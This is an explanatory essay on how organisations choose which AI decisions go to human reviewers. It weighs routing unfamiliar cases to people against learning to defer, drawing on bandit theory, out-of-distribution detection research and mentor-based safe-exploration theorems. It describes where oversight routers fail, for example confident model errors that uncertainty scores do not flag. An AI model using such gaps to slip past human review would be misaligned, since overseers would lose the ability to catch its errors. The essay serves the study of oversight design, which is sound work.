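# Should unfamiliar cases go to people? Dividing exploration and exploitation between humans and AI in oversight

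## The choice of which cases people see

Human oversight of an AI system means people check, correct or take over some of its decisions. Organisations rely on it in medical screening, fraud detection, tax auditing, content moderation and other fields where a model can process far more cases than any staff could read. Most decisions there take effect without anyone looking at them, so somebody has to choose the few that people will see.

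The rule or model that chooses which cases people see is called a router. Sending a case to a person is called deferral, and the cases sent form the review queue. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) defines the router as a function that takes a case and returns 0 if the machine is to decide it and 1 if a person is. The paper contrasts this with a simpler arrangement, in which the machine proposes an answer to every case and a person accepts or rejects each one. A dermatologist could work that way through one clinic's photographs of suspected melanomas, but would not have time to review a whole country's, so a router would have to choose which ones the dermatologist sees.

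Suppose an insurer's model decides 100,000 claims a month, and staff can review 2,000 of them. This month, 200 of the claims rely on a kind of forged repair invoice that did not exist when the insurer trained the model. Nobody at the insurer knows about these forgeries yet. The model is unsure about 50 of the 200 claims, meaning that it gives no answer a high probability, and it is confidently wrong about the other 150. It is also unsure about many ordinary claims, which compete for the same 2,000 reviews.

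### Exploration and exploitation

The insurer can spend its reviews on claims it already understands or on claims it does not, and organisations faced similar choices long before they had models. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described the choice as one between "the exploration of new possibilities and the exploitation of old certainties". Exploration covers search, experiment and risk taking; exploitation covers refinement, efficiency and execution. Both need the same scarce money and time. March argued that organisations tend to favour exploitation even when they shouldn't, because its returns are surer, come sooner and are closer to the people who did the work. An organisation that learns from its own results therefore gets better at what it already does, and may end up stuck with an inferior method that it has mastered. An insurer that scored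 its reviewers by errors caught per hour would probably drift the same way, because reviewing familiar frauds produces results at once, while an hour on an odd-looking claim usually turns up nothing.

March backed part of this with a simulation. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1, and 50 individuals hold beliefs about them. An organisational code of accepted beliefs is updated from the individuals who are more accurate than the code, while all the individuals learn from the code. Beliefs converge, and once everyone agrees, nobody can learn anything more from the others or the code, even if some of the shared beliefs are false. March then let each fact flip with a probability of 0.02 per period. Without newcomers, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance. When each individual had a one-in-ten chance per period of being replaced by an uninformed recruit,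 the code stayed moderately accurate. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but their knowledge overlapped less with the code.

This toy example has no cases and no router, but it suggests that a reviewer who is worse than the model on the average case might still be worth having. It does not settle who should explore. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues simulated organisations that contain both people and machine learners. They found that machine learning can reduce the need for human exploration, and that human adjustments to the machines mostly helped but did harm under some conditions.

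Statisticians came to the same trade-off through the bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who earns a dollar for every head. A player who picks one coin at random and sticks to it loses up to 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with someone who knows which coin is better. Staying with a coin after a head and switching after a tail cuts the worst long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. Robbins then gave a rule that drives the loss per toss towards zero. The player tosses each coin at preset times, which become increasingly rare, and otherwise uses the coin with the better average so far. According to *The Finite-Horizon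 Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), Thompson had posed the problem in 1933, apparently unknown to Robbins.

The player has to explore because they see only the payoff of the option they choose. Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that someone who always picks the first option cannot learn that the second is better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that the greedy strategy, always taking what looks best so far, fails for this reason. It also shows that with A options and T rounds, the smallest achievable total shortfall against a player who knew the best option from the start grows in proportion to √(AT). This is slower than T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as play goes on.

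A human review is like a toss of the coin in that it can reveal the right answer for the claim under review, but not for the rest of the stream. But in the basic bandit problem, a single player both explores and exploits, and knows the options from the start, whereas nobody had listed forged invoices as an option. The theory implies that someone must keep exploring, but we need separate evidence that a person should do it while the AI exploits.

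### Unfamiliar, rare, hard, unsure

"Send people the difficult cases" is an ambiguous routing rule, because "difficult" can refer to at least four properties, and a case can have any one of them without the other three.

A case is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it is unlike those the model was trained on. Suppose a model learned to read handwritten claim forms and the insurer then switches to typed ones. The typed characters are unfamiliar to the model. They are now common and easy for people to read, and the model may well read them correctly and with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) classifies this change as a covariate shift, in which the input looks different but the right answer stays the same. The paper distinguishes it from a semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class the model was never trained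 on. A model that learned only to tell cars from trucks has no correct label for a dog, and may confidently label it a truck if the features it uses happen to match.

A case can be rare but still familiar to the model. An insurer may receive a claim for a greenhouse struck by lightning only once a year, but if the training data included a number of such claims and the policy wording is plain, the model can decide the next one correctly and confidently. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) distinguishes rare cases, which lie in the tail of the distribution that produced the training data, from out-of-distribution cases, which lie outside it.

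A hard case is one that a competent judge, with the information available, often gets wrong. Minor neck injuries after car accidents could be an example. The insurer sees them every day, so they are neither rare nor unfamiliar, yet the file often cannot show whether the injury is real. If past staff nearly always paid such claims, a model that learned from their decisions will pay them too, with high confidence. (Hardness also depends on who is deciding. The dog is hopeless for the car-and-truck model and trivial for a child.)

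That leaves cases the model is unsure about. The usual measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its most likely answer, which can be low even when the case is familiar. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, show things from more than one class, such as a laptop on a desk. A person has no trouble with such a picture, and the model has seen many like it, but the model has to divide its probability between two correct labels. Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate these familiar pictures from pictures of classes outside the training set. It scored around 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

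The last two properties are the most common stand-ins for the first. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says that model uncertainty should be the "premier method" for detecting out-of-distribution input, because epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, ought to be low where the model has training data and high everywhere else. Li and colleagues dispute this reasoning. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits, and an input that fits none of them can still look very much like one of them. Across 14 image models, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed as familiar, over 60% of the unfamiliar ones passed too. A language model that was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs let through more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. In a small test with airplanes, dogs and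 trucks, epistemic uncertainty became a worse detector as the training set grew, because the added data reduced uncertainty about the model's parameters but gave it no information about what else it might encounter. This evidence seems decisive on the narrow point that a model's uncertainty and an input's unfamiliarity are different properties. Uncertainty could still be of some use to a router, but how much has to be tested.

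People also can't tell from a low confidence score why the model is unsure. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which 20% of the pictures were atypical, 20% had scrambled labels and the rest were ordinary. Under plain training, the atypical and scrambled pictures ended up in the same range of low scores, so ranking by score could not separate them. The two groups separated only when the researchers added flipped or cropped copies of the pictures during training, which raised the scores of the atypical pictures while those of the scrambled ones mostly stayed at the bottom. This matters to an insurer because a queue sorted by confidence mixes atypical claims, where more examples would help the model learn, with pure noise, where they would not.

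Research on models that can withhold answers makes a similar distinction. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) separates ambiguity rejection, where the model abstains because a case lies near the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, where it abstains because the case lies far from the training data. Its example of novelty rejection is a medical model that gives no prediction for patients younger than any it was trained on. Such a patient may be far from the boundary, so a model that relies only on a confidence score to decide when to abstain could still make a prediction.

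### Errors with and without a warning

Two terms describe how confidence and error combine. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, define known unknowns as cases on which the model has low confidence and errs, and unknown unknowns as cases on which it has high confidence and errs. They take the terms from earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who in *Beat the Machine* had challenged workers to find such hidden errors. The illustration in Lakkaraju and colleagues is a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in that data, so the model may learn to use nothing else, and it then calls a white dog a cat with high confidence. (They also built a method for searching out such cases on a fixed budget of human answers.)

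The insurer's 150 confidently wrong decisions are unknown unknowns, while the model's errors on the 50 claims it is unsure about are known unknowns. Unknown unknowns can also occur in familiar cases. If some of the neck injuries that the model confidently pays for are faked, those decisions are unknown unknowns too, even though such claims are the most ordinary part of the insurer's business.

Noticing that a case is of a new kind (novelty detection) is also different from deciding the case correctly. A reviewer may correctly reject a claim with a forged invoice because the claim missed the deadline, and learn nothing about forged invoices. Another may find the invoice odd, ask colleagues whether they have seen others like it, and then pay the claim by mistake. The first reviewer did better on that claim, but the second may have helped the insurer more, because once staff know that such forgeries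 exist, they can look for others, retrain the model or change the rules. A study that measures only how often reviewers decide correctly, or only how often they raise a flag, will miss one of these two skills.

### Four rules and what divides them

Four rules for filling the review queue have serious support:

- Send people the unfamiliar cases and leave the familiar ones to the AI, so that somebody examines each new kind.
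- Send each case to whoever is likelier to be right about it, after counting the cost of a person's time, which is what researchers train a system to do in learning to defer.
- Give people a random share of all cases, whatever the model says about them.
- Let models search the stream for novelty, and have people check what they find.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. One is whether people or models are better at noticing novelty. If people are, there is a strong case for giving them the unfamiliar cases, but if models are, people may be more useful checking what the models find. Another is whether a model can tell which cases to hand over. A router that sends people the unfamiliar claims, or the ones a person would get right, has to recognise those claims before anyone has reviewed them, and low confidence would not flag the insurer's 150 confident errors. A random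 draw doesn't have to recognise them, which is much of its appeal, but most of the claims it selects for review are ordinary.

The remaining dispute is over how people judge cases that a model has picked for them. A reviewer who knows that the queue holds only suspicious claims may look harder at each one, or may treat the model's selection as partly settling the question. A reviewer who sees only unusual claims might also forget what an ordinary claim looks like, and so become less able to notice a strange one.

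## The case for giving people the unfamiliar cases

The player in Robbins's coin problem could explore safely, because a bad toss lost a dollar and left both coins available for the next one. The strongest argument for sending unfamiliar cases to people starts from mistakes that cannot be undone. A surgical robot that experiments with an untested cut may kill the patient, and a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A machine must not learn by trial which actions are dangerous in this way, so someone who already knows the dangers should act wherever the machine has no experience to rely on.

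Between 2020 and 2025, two groups of researchers formalized this argument in theorems. Their models contain a learning system and a mentor, possibly a person, who chooses an action whenever the system requests one. The theorems support the argument, but they rely on strong assumptions about the mentor.

### Why an agent cannot try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study what exploration does to an agent in a world where some mistakes are permanent. An agent here is a program that repeatedly chooses an action, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Much of the theory of such agents assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any environment whose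 probabilities a computer program could calculate.

They then consider asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment of this kind, such an agent's expected future reward eventually comes as close as you like to the best achievable from its current position. This is a weak guarantee, because that position may be terrible. An agent caught in an inescapable trap satisfies it perfectly, since all its possible actions there are equally good.

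Even this weak guarantee turns out to be ruinous. Take any event at all. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent either makes the event happen or reaches a point after which the event is inaccessible, meaning roughly that no recognisable opportunity to bring it about ever comes again. Now let the event be the agent's own destruction. Either the agent gets destroyed, or it permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others. (Their comparison is with mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.)

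The proof depends on a lemma that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose an agent has pressed a red button ten times, with poor results, and never presses it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after an eleventh press. In that environment, an agent that never presses the button again falls permanently short of the best achievable reward, which contradicts the guarantee. So the agent must press an eleventh time, and the same reasoning applies to every later press. If every press carries at least a probability ε of destruction, the chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

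The argument needs one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It says that in the true environment, no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. An agent already in such a heaven could stop exploring without missing anything. The assumption seems mild for any real task, and the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even without it.

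An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. In a small example from the same paper, one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 after that. Trying the uncertain option once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103, and further tries are no longer worth the lost reward. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore stops exploring, even though it may be missing a better option.

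### Letting a mentor do the exploring

The agent could also get someone else to explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that starts with probabilities over possible environments and over its mentor's possible policies (rules for choosing actions). At each step, Mentee either exploits, by taking the action with the highest expected reward under its current probabilities, or explores, which it always does by letting the mentor choose the action.

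The chance of handing over rises with the expected information gain, which is how far a stretch of mentor-led steps would shift Mentee's probabilities on average. The chance is a weighted average of terms of the form min{1, ηV/m}, where V is the expected information gain from m steps with the mentor and η is a constant that sets how readily the agent asks. Cohen and colleagues work out V for an ordinary two-armed bandit and find that, after n pulls of an arm, the expected gain from one more pull falls in proportion to 1/n. An agent that asks when it has much to learn will therefore ask mostly about things it has rarely seen.

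Mentee's probability of handing over to the mentor therefore goes to zero, and its expected future reward ends up at least as high as the mentor's (provided rewards in the distant future count for little). The probability falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and so has a limited amount to learn. Once it has learned all it can from the mentor, Mentee can predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and would switch to it if its own were worse.

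Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells dispensed a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. It did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favoured this division of labour in one respect, because the researchers told the mentor where every trap was. But it shows that a mentor who is bad at the task can still be useful for knowing what to avoid.

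Mentee's safe exploration doesn't guarantee that it exploits safely. Cohen and colleagues concede that an agent that generalises badly could act disastrously on a step where it did not ask for help. The insurer's model makes this kind of error when it confidently pays the 150 forged-invoice claims.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) tried to close that gap in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their "unknown unknowns" are dangers that nobody has listed, a broader category than a model's confident errors. Their agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

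Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It also calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It then draws a random positive number Z and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. For example, if X is 0.9 and Y is 0.4, it defers only if Z is less than 0.5. It also defers whenever Y is zero, which means that every plan open to it might be worthless.

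Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent also matches its mentor in the long run, with a probability of deferring that goes to zero. Their safety theorem is stronger than anything Mentee offers. Take some event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, and that a program with limited time and memory could recognise. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, on a step that the mentor did not choose, is at most

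(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent gave to the true environment at the start. The constant c compares this with the starting probability of a rival model, which is identical except that all reward stops once the accident happens. As long as the accident has not happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so with β close enough to 1 the rival always remains in the set of models that the agent takes seriously. Any plan that causes the accident then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan, or asks the mentor if there isn't one. Nobody has to describe the accident in advance, which is what makes the result attractive for dangers that nobody has thought of.

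The bound can easily be too loose to rule anything out, though. If c · w is one in a million, the upper limit on the probability is 50,000 when β = 0.95, and it drops below 1 only when β exceeds 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter answer that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise w a great deal. They also accept that nobody can compute the agent except for very simple sets of models.

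They also argue that if the machine proposes actions and the mentor steps in when a proposal looks dangerous, the mentor may fail to recognise a long and complicated series of actions that ends in disaster, even one the mentor would never wander into unaided. On this reasoning, it is safer for a person to act in unfamiliar territory than to approve or veto the machine's proposals there.

### Asking for help far from past cases

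Mentee asks for help when it stands to learn a lot, and the pessimistic agent asks when the mentor might do much better. Neither checks whether the present case is unlike earlier ones. The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) comes closer to the rule of giving people the unfamiliar cases, because it measures unfamiliarity directly as distance from past cases.

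In their model, a system receives an input x in each round and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it which action to take. The payoff μ(x, y) of taking action y on input x is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, which hides how small risks compound. A system with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

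Plaut and colleagues score the system by its regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs minus the system's own:

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

π is the mentor's policy, yₜ is what the system does in round t, and the products run over all rounds. When the system asks, it gets the payoff of the mentor's action. The goal is for the total regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, whereas ordinary theory requires only that the average regret per round does. The system also never sees its payoffs, just as a driver knows whether they crashed but not how likely a crash was.

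With so little feedback, the system needs some licence to apply the mentor's answer on one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, on input x, between doing what the mentor would do there and doing what the mentor would do on x′. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two inputs. So using the mentor's answer from another case reduces safety little if that case is nearby, but may reduce it a lot if the case is distant.

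Suppose a system reads X-rays and can either discharge a patient or order a biopsy. It considers only the size of a spot, and it asks a doctor for help unless a past case with the answer it plans to give is within 0.5 mm in size. So far the doctor has answered two requests, saying "discharge" for a 3 mm spot and "biopsy" for a 9 mm spot.

| New spot | System's proposal | Nearest past spot with that answer | Distance | What happens |
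|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 mm | discharge | 3 mm | 0.1 mm | The system acts |
| 5 mm | discharge | 3 mm | 2 mm | The system asks |
| 8.8 mm | discharge | 3 mm | 5.8 mm | The system asks |

The last row shows why the rule compares a new case only with past cases that got the same answer. The 8.8 mm spot is very close to a case the doctor has seen, but the doctor ordered a biopsy for that one, so it doesn't support a discharge. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing the doctor's 3 mm answer for the 3.1 mm spot reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. For the 5 mm spot, the reduction could be as much as 0.02, and the system asks the doctor.

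Local generalization is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches its maximum of 1. In that case, the system almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their construction places inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Because there are more sections than requests, the system has to guess in most of them.

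Each wrong guess carries little risk of catastrophe, because local generalization limits the risk in each section, but the risks add up over many guesses. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a system that has asked about 1,000 of the sections takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's behaviour has a pattern. They assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the usual sense, which roughly means that the class is too limited to fit every possible arrangement of answers. (The technical condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how rich a class is.) Under that assumption, they give an algorithm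 whose regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The algorithm combines a standard method called Hedge with the distance rule from the X-ray example. Hedge keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it whenever the policy disagrees with the mentor, which limits how many mistakes the system makes. The distance rule limits how bad any one mistake can be.

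Hedge adjusts its weights using the mentor's answers, which it gets by querying the mentor with a small fixed probability in every round, whatever the input. So the algorithm behind the best theorem in favour of giving people the unfamiliar cases also shows people a random sample of all cases. Without that sample, the weights would never change, and the system would keep making the same errors on inputs close to old ones. The theorem therefore does not apply to a router that sends people only unfamiliar cases.

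### What the 2025 sequel adds

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that must earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe, because a system can easily avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful. The system's actions determine what it faces next, and it cannot return from some states.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the system cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside information. Asymptotic optimality does not help, because an agent stuck in Hell counts as optimal once no available action would do better. Plaut and colleagues therefore run the mentor and the system separately from the same starting point and compare their total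 rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the system doesn't, the system falls another unit of reward behind in every round after the first.

Plaut and colleagues build up the algorithm in stages in their proof. They start with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer in every round, then let it see answers in only a random fraction of rounds. Next they add the distance rule, so that the learner also asks about unfamiliar inputs. The final step leaves the algorithm unchanged and splits the lost reward into two parts, one from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and one from acting worse within a situation. Both parts stay small if the system is good enough at avoiding catastrophe in the sense of the earlier paper. The average shortfall per round and the rate of asking both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier proof of this for a world with irreversible actions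 and infinitely many states.

According to the sequel, asking for help in every unfamiliar case need not reduce a system's long-run performance, at least relative to the mentor. This addresses an objection that a critic could raise even after accepting the earlier theorem, that such a system would be safe but mediocre.

However, the rate of requests may take a very long time to fall. The theorem's upper limit on the number of requests grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of features that describe an input. Leaving out constants, the limit for 100,000 claims is about 5,600 requests with one feature and about 59,000 with ten, while the insurer can review only 2,000. With ten features, the limit would fall to 2% of claims only after roughly 10³⁷ claims. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a stock of past data would lower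 them considerably, because the system would not have to cover the whole space of inputs with questions. But the theorem does not show that a small review team can keep up with everything new, and Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### How good the mentor has to be

All of these guarantees compare the system with its mentor, so they don't ensure that the mentor does well on a new case. Suppose the mentor's payoff is 0.999 per round over 10,000 rounds. The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is then about 1 in 22,000, and a system that causes a catastrophe in the first round has a regret of less than 0.0001, which is almost perfect by the formula. Plaut and colleagues acknowledged this in the 2024 paper. They think that anyone running a high-stakes application should make sure it has a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if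 no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

That condition seems reasonable for surgery. A case that is new to the machine may be routine for a senior surgeon, who can draw on training and colleagues that the machine never had. The condition fails in the forged-invoice example. Nobody at the insurer knows about the forgeries, so a reviewer who receives the first such claim may well pay it. The model would have paid it too, so its regret on that claim is zero even though the insurer loses the money.

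The example also shows that "exploration" has two meanings in this debate. March's explorers look for something that nobody in the organisation knows. In these theorems, the mentor already has an answer to every question, and only the machine lacks it. Handing over an unfamiliar case is exploration for the machine, but the mentor is exploiting what they already know. The theorems therefore give good reason to send a case to a person who has the relevant knowledge. They give no reason to think that people are better at discovering what nobody knows yet, which is an empirical question about human skill on new cases.

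Cohen and Hutter's point about habits has a similar limit. A pilot who flies as they always have will avoid many dangers they could never list. But a claims reviewer doesn't choose which claims come in, so they can't avoid dangerous ones this way, and sticking to sound habits may mean paying one.

The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, so the same input is always answered by the same rule. Real reviewers get tired, disagree with one another, and learn. Once someone at the insurer discovers the forgeries, the right treatment of similar invoices changes, and the earlier "pay" answers in the system's memory become misleading. A distance rule would still treat those claims as familiar and keep paying them. This gap matters because the main benefit people hope to get from having someone examine new kinds of case is that the organisation will change how it handles them.

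Measuring how far a new case is from familiar ones is also hard. Plaut and colleagues discuss the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots in their 2025 paper. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, two nearly identical spots would need different treatment, and local generalization would fail for any description that treats size as a plain number. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the system needs only a way to measure the distance between new and old cases, not the description itself. They compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases, which they call a major open problem. Li and colleagues' image models failed to flag most unfamiliar pictures, which suggests that such a detector is far off. Forgery makes the problem harder because a forger tries to make an invoice as close as possible to genuine ones on every feature the insurer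 looks at, so the most dangerous new claims may also look the most familiar.

These objections narrow the argument, but they don't affect its core claim that trial and error is the wrong way to learn about irreversible harm. The argument is strongest where mistakes are permanent, where the person has knowledge that the machine lacks, and where a new case is recognizably new.

### People and machines exploring inside an organisation

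Much of the work that organisations give to AI has lower stakes than surgery. If an insurer wrongly pays a claim, it loses some money and can change its rules next month. For decisions like these, the case for human exploration depends less on avoiding catastrophe than on March's worry that an organisation which only exploits will stop learning. People who examine unfamiliar cases might help an organisation that runs mostly on a model to keep learning, as the uninformed recruits did in March's simulation.

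Sturm and colleagues test this with simulations that build on March's. *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning of a human-machine hybrid* (Zhang, 2023), which extends their model, describes how it works. Machine learners learn both from people and independently, and they add what they learn to the organisation's shared knowledge, so that knowledge no longer has to come from people alone.

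The finding that machine learning can reduce the need for human exploration is a reason not to give that job to people. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, adds that this happens when the machine learners have a high learning capability from the start. Such systems can take over exploratory tasks, which counteracts the tendency to favour exploitation that March described, and people can then learn at whatever pace suits them. Sturm suggests that organisations should consider moving research and development money into setting the systems up well.

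The result changed when the environment was turbulent. Effective learning then required people to explore and the organisation to quickly record the beliefs of its most knowledgeable people. Capable machine learners sped up that recording, so they became more useful as turbulence increased. Learning in these conditions depended on both people and machines, and neither could replace the other as explorer.

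Whether human adjustments to the machines helped depended on how capable the machines were and whether the people were exploring. With weak machines, adjustments helped, and if the people were exploring, more intensive adjustment helped more. With capable machines and people who were exploring, the benefit rose up to a point and then fell, plausibly because people trying out many uncertain ideas overwrite good machine knowledge with bad guesses if they intervene too often. Sturm concludes that organisations need at least a moderate amount of adjustment and should never take people out of the loop altogether.

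These simulations refute any general claim that an organisation with machine learners must leave exploration to its people. But the modellers chose how capable the machines were, so a manager can't use the simulations to judge whether a particular fraud model counts as capable. In this kind of model, a false belief only lowers the organisation's accuracy, so the results don't bear on Cohen's and Plaut's argument about irreversible harm. The simulated organisation also has no queue of cases to divide between people and machines.

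A trading firm studied in *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the division this view recommends. People and a machine learning system did the same job there, choosing which trading algorithm should carry out each order. Sturm reports that the human traders had more than 190 algorithms to choose from. They had picked 22 of these for the system, along with four measurements for describing the state of the market. The system learned quickly from several thousand trades within these limits, but it could not use any other algorithm or react to anything the four measurements left out. The traders also read the news and broker reports. They ended up in the more exploratory role, while the system mostly exploited.

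A system with such a narrow view can represent an unprecedented market as four ordinary numbers, and no calculation on those numbers would show that anything was new. Someone with other information has to notice the change and give the system more inputs, and Sturm argues that traders can do this well only if they keep trading themselves. This is perhaps the best organisational argument for leaving people some of the unfamiliar work. It depends on people having information that the system lacks, so it would apply less to a machine that received the same news as the traders.

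The trade-by-trade results were less favourable to human judgement. In February 2021 the system began showing the traders its advice on each order. Their choices had matched what it would have advised on 5.3% of trades before then, and matched its advice on 34.0% afterwards. Trades on which they followed the advice had a median performance of 5.3 on the firm's scale. The median was 2.4 when they chose something the system rated slightly lower, and close to zero for larger departures. This is a correlation from one firm, and one of the researchers worked there as a trader, but it fits the bandit theory, in which exploring gives a worse result on the trade at hand and is worthwhile only if someone learns from it. The study didn't measure any later benefit from the traders' departures. The firm also didn't send the traders the unfamiliar orders in particular, so the case shows people exploring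 alongside a machine but doesn't test the rule of routing unfamiliar cases to people.

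## The case for sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

The traders at that firm tended to do worse when they departed from the machine's advice. A manager who cared only about the current order would let them decide only when they were more likely than the machine to be right. Learning to defer is a training method based on this idea. On this view, people should review the cases where each review adds the most accuracy. Unfamiliarity is not in itself a reason to involve a person, who may do even worse than the model on a case that is new to both.

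Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and often misses melanomas without pigment. A router that followed the model's uncertainty would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor misses even more of them, it may be better to let the model decide despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over cases more readily than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

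### Chow's rule and the price of silence

The mathematics began with C. K. Chow, who wrote about character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding an answer costs c, whatever the case. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore answer when

p ≥ 1 − c

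and otherwise stay silent. With c = 0.1, it answers only when it is at least 90% sure. Chow's proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, which no real system can assume.

An insurer rarely knows c, but it knows how many claims its staff can read, and selective prediction can start from that number. Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it doesn't. Ruggieri and Pugnana define coverage as the share of cases the model answers, E[g(x)], and selective risk as its average loss on those cases, E[loss · g(x)] / E[g(x)]. A developer can fix a minimum coverage and look for the lowest selective risk, or fix a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage. The developer usually uses a held-out set of labelled cases to pick the confidence threshold above which the model answers.

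For the insurer, reviewing 2,000 of 100,000 claims gives a coverage of 98%. Suppose the model would get 5,000 of the claims wrong. If the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence include 800 of those errors, the model's error rate on the rest falls from 5% to about 4.3%. If confidence were unrelated to error, those 2,000 claims would include only about 100 errors, and the rate would stay at 5%.

Selective risk leaves out what happens to the claims in the queue. It is 4.3% whether the reviewers correct all 800 errors or none.

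### Putting the person into the loss

Madras and colleagues closed this gap by replacing the fixed cost of silence with the person's own loss. Let s be 1 if the system passes a case to the person and 0 if it doesn't. The system's total loss over all cases is then

Σ [ (1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (person's loss) + s · γ ],

where γ is the price of a review. They prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the older problem with a constant cost. Chow's rule is thus the special case in which the person is equally good at everything.

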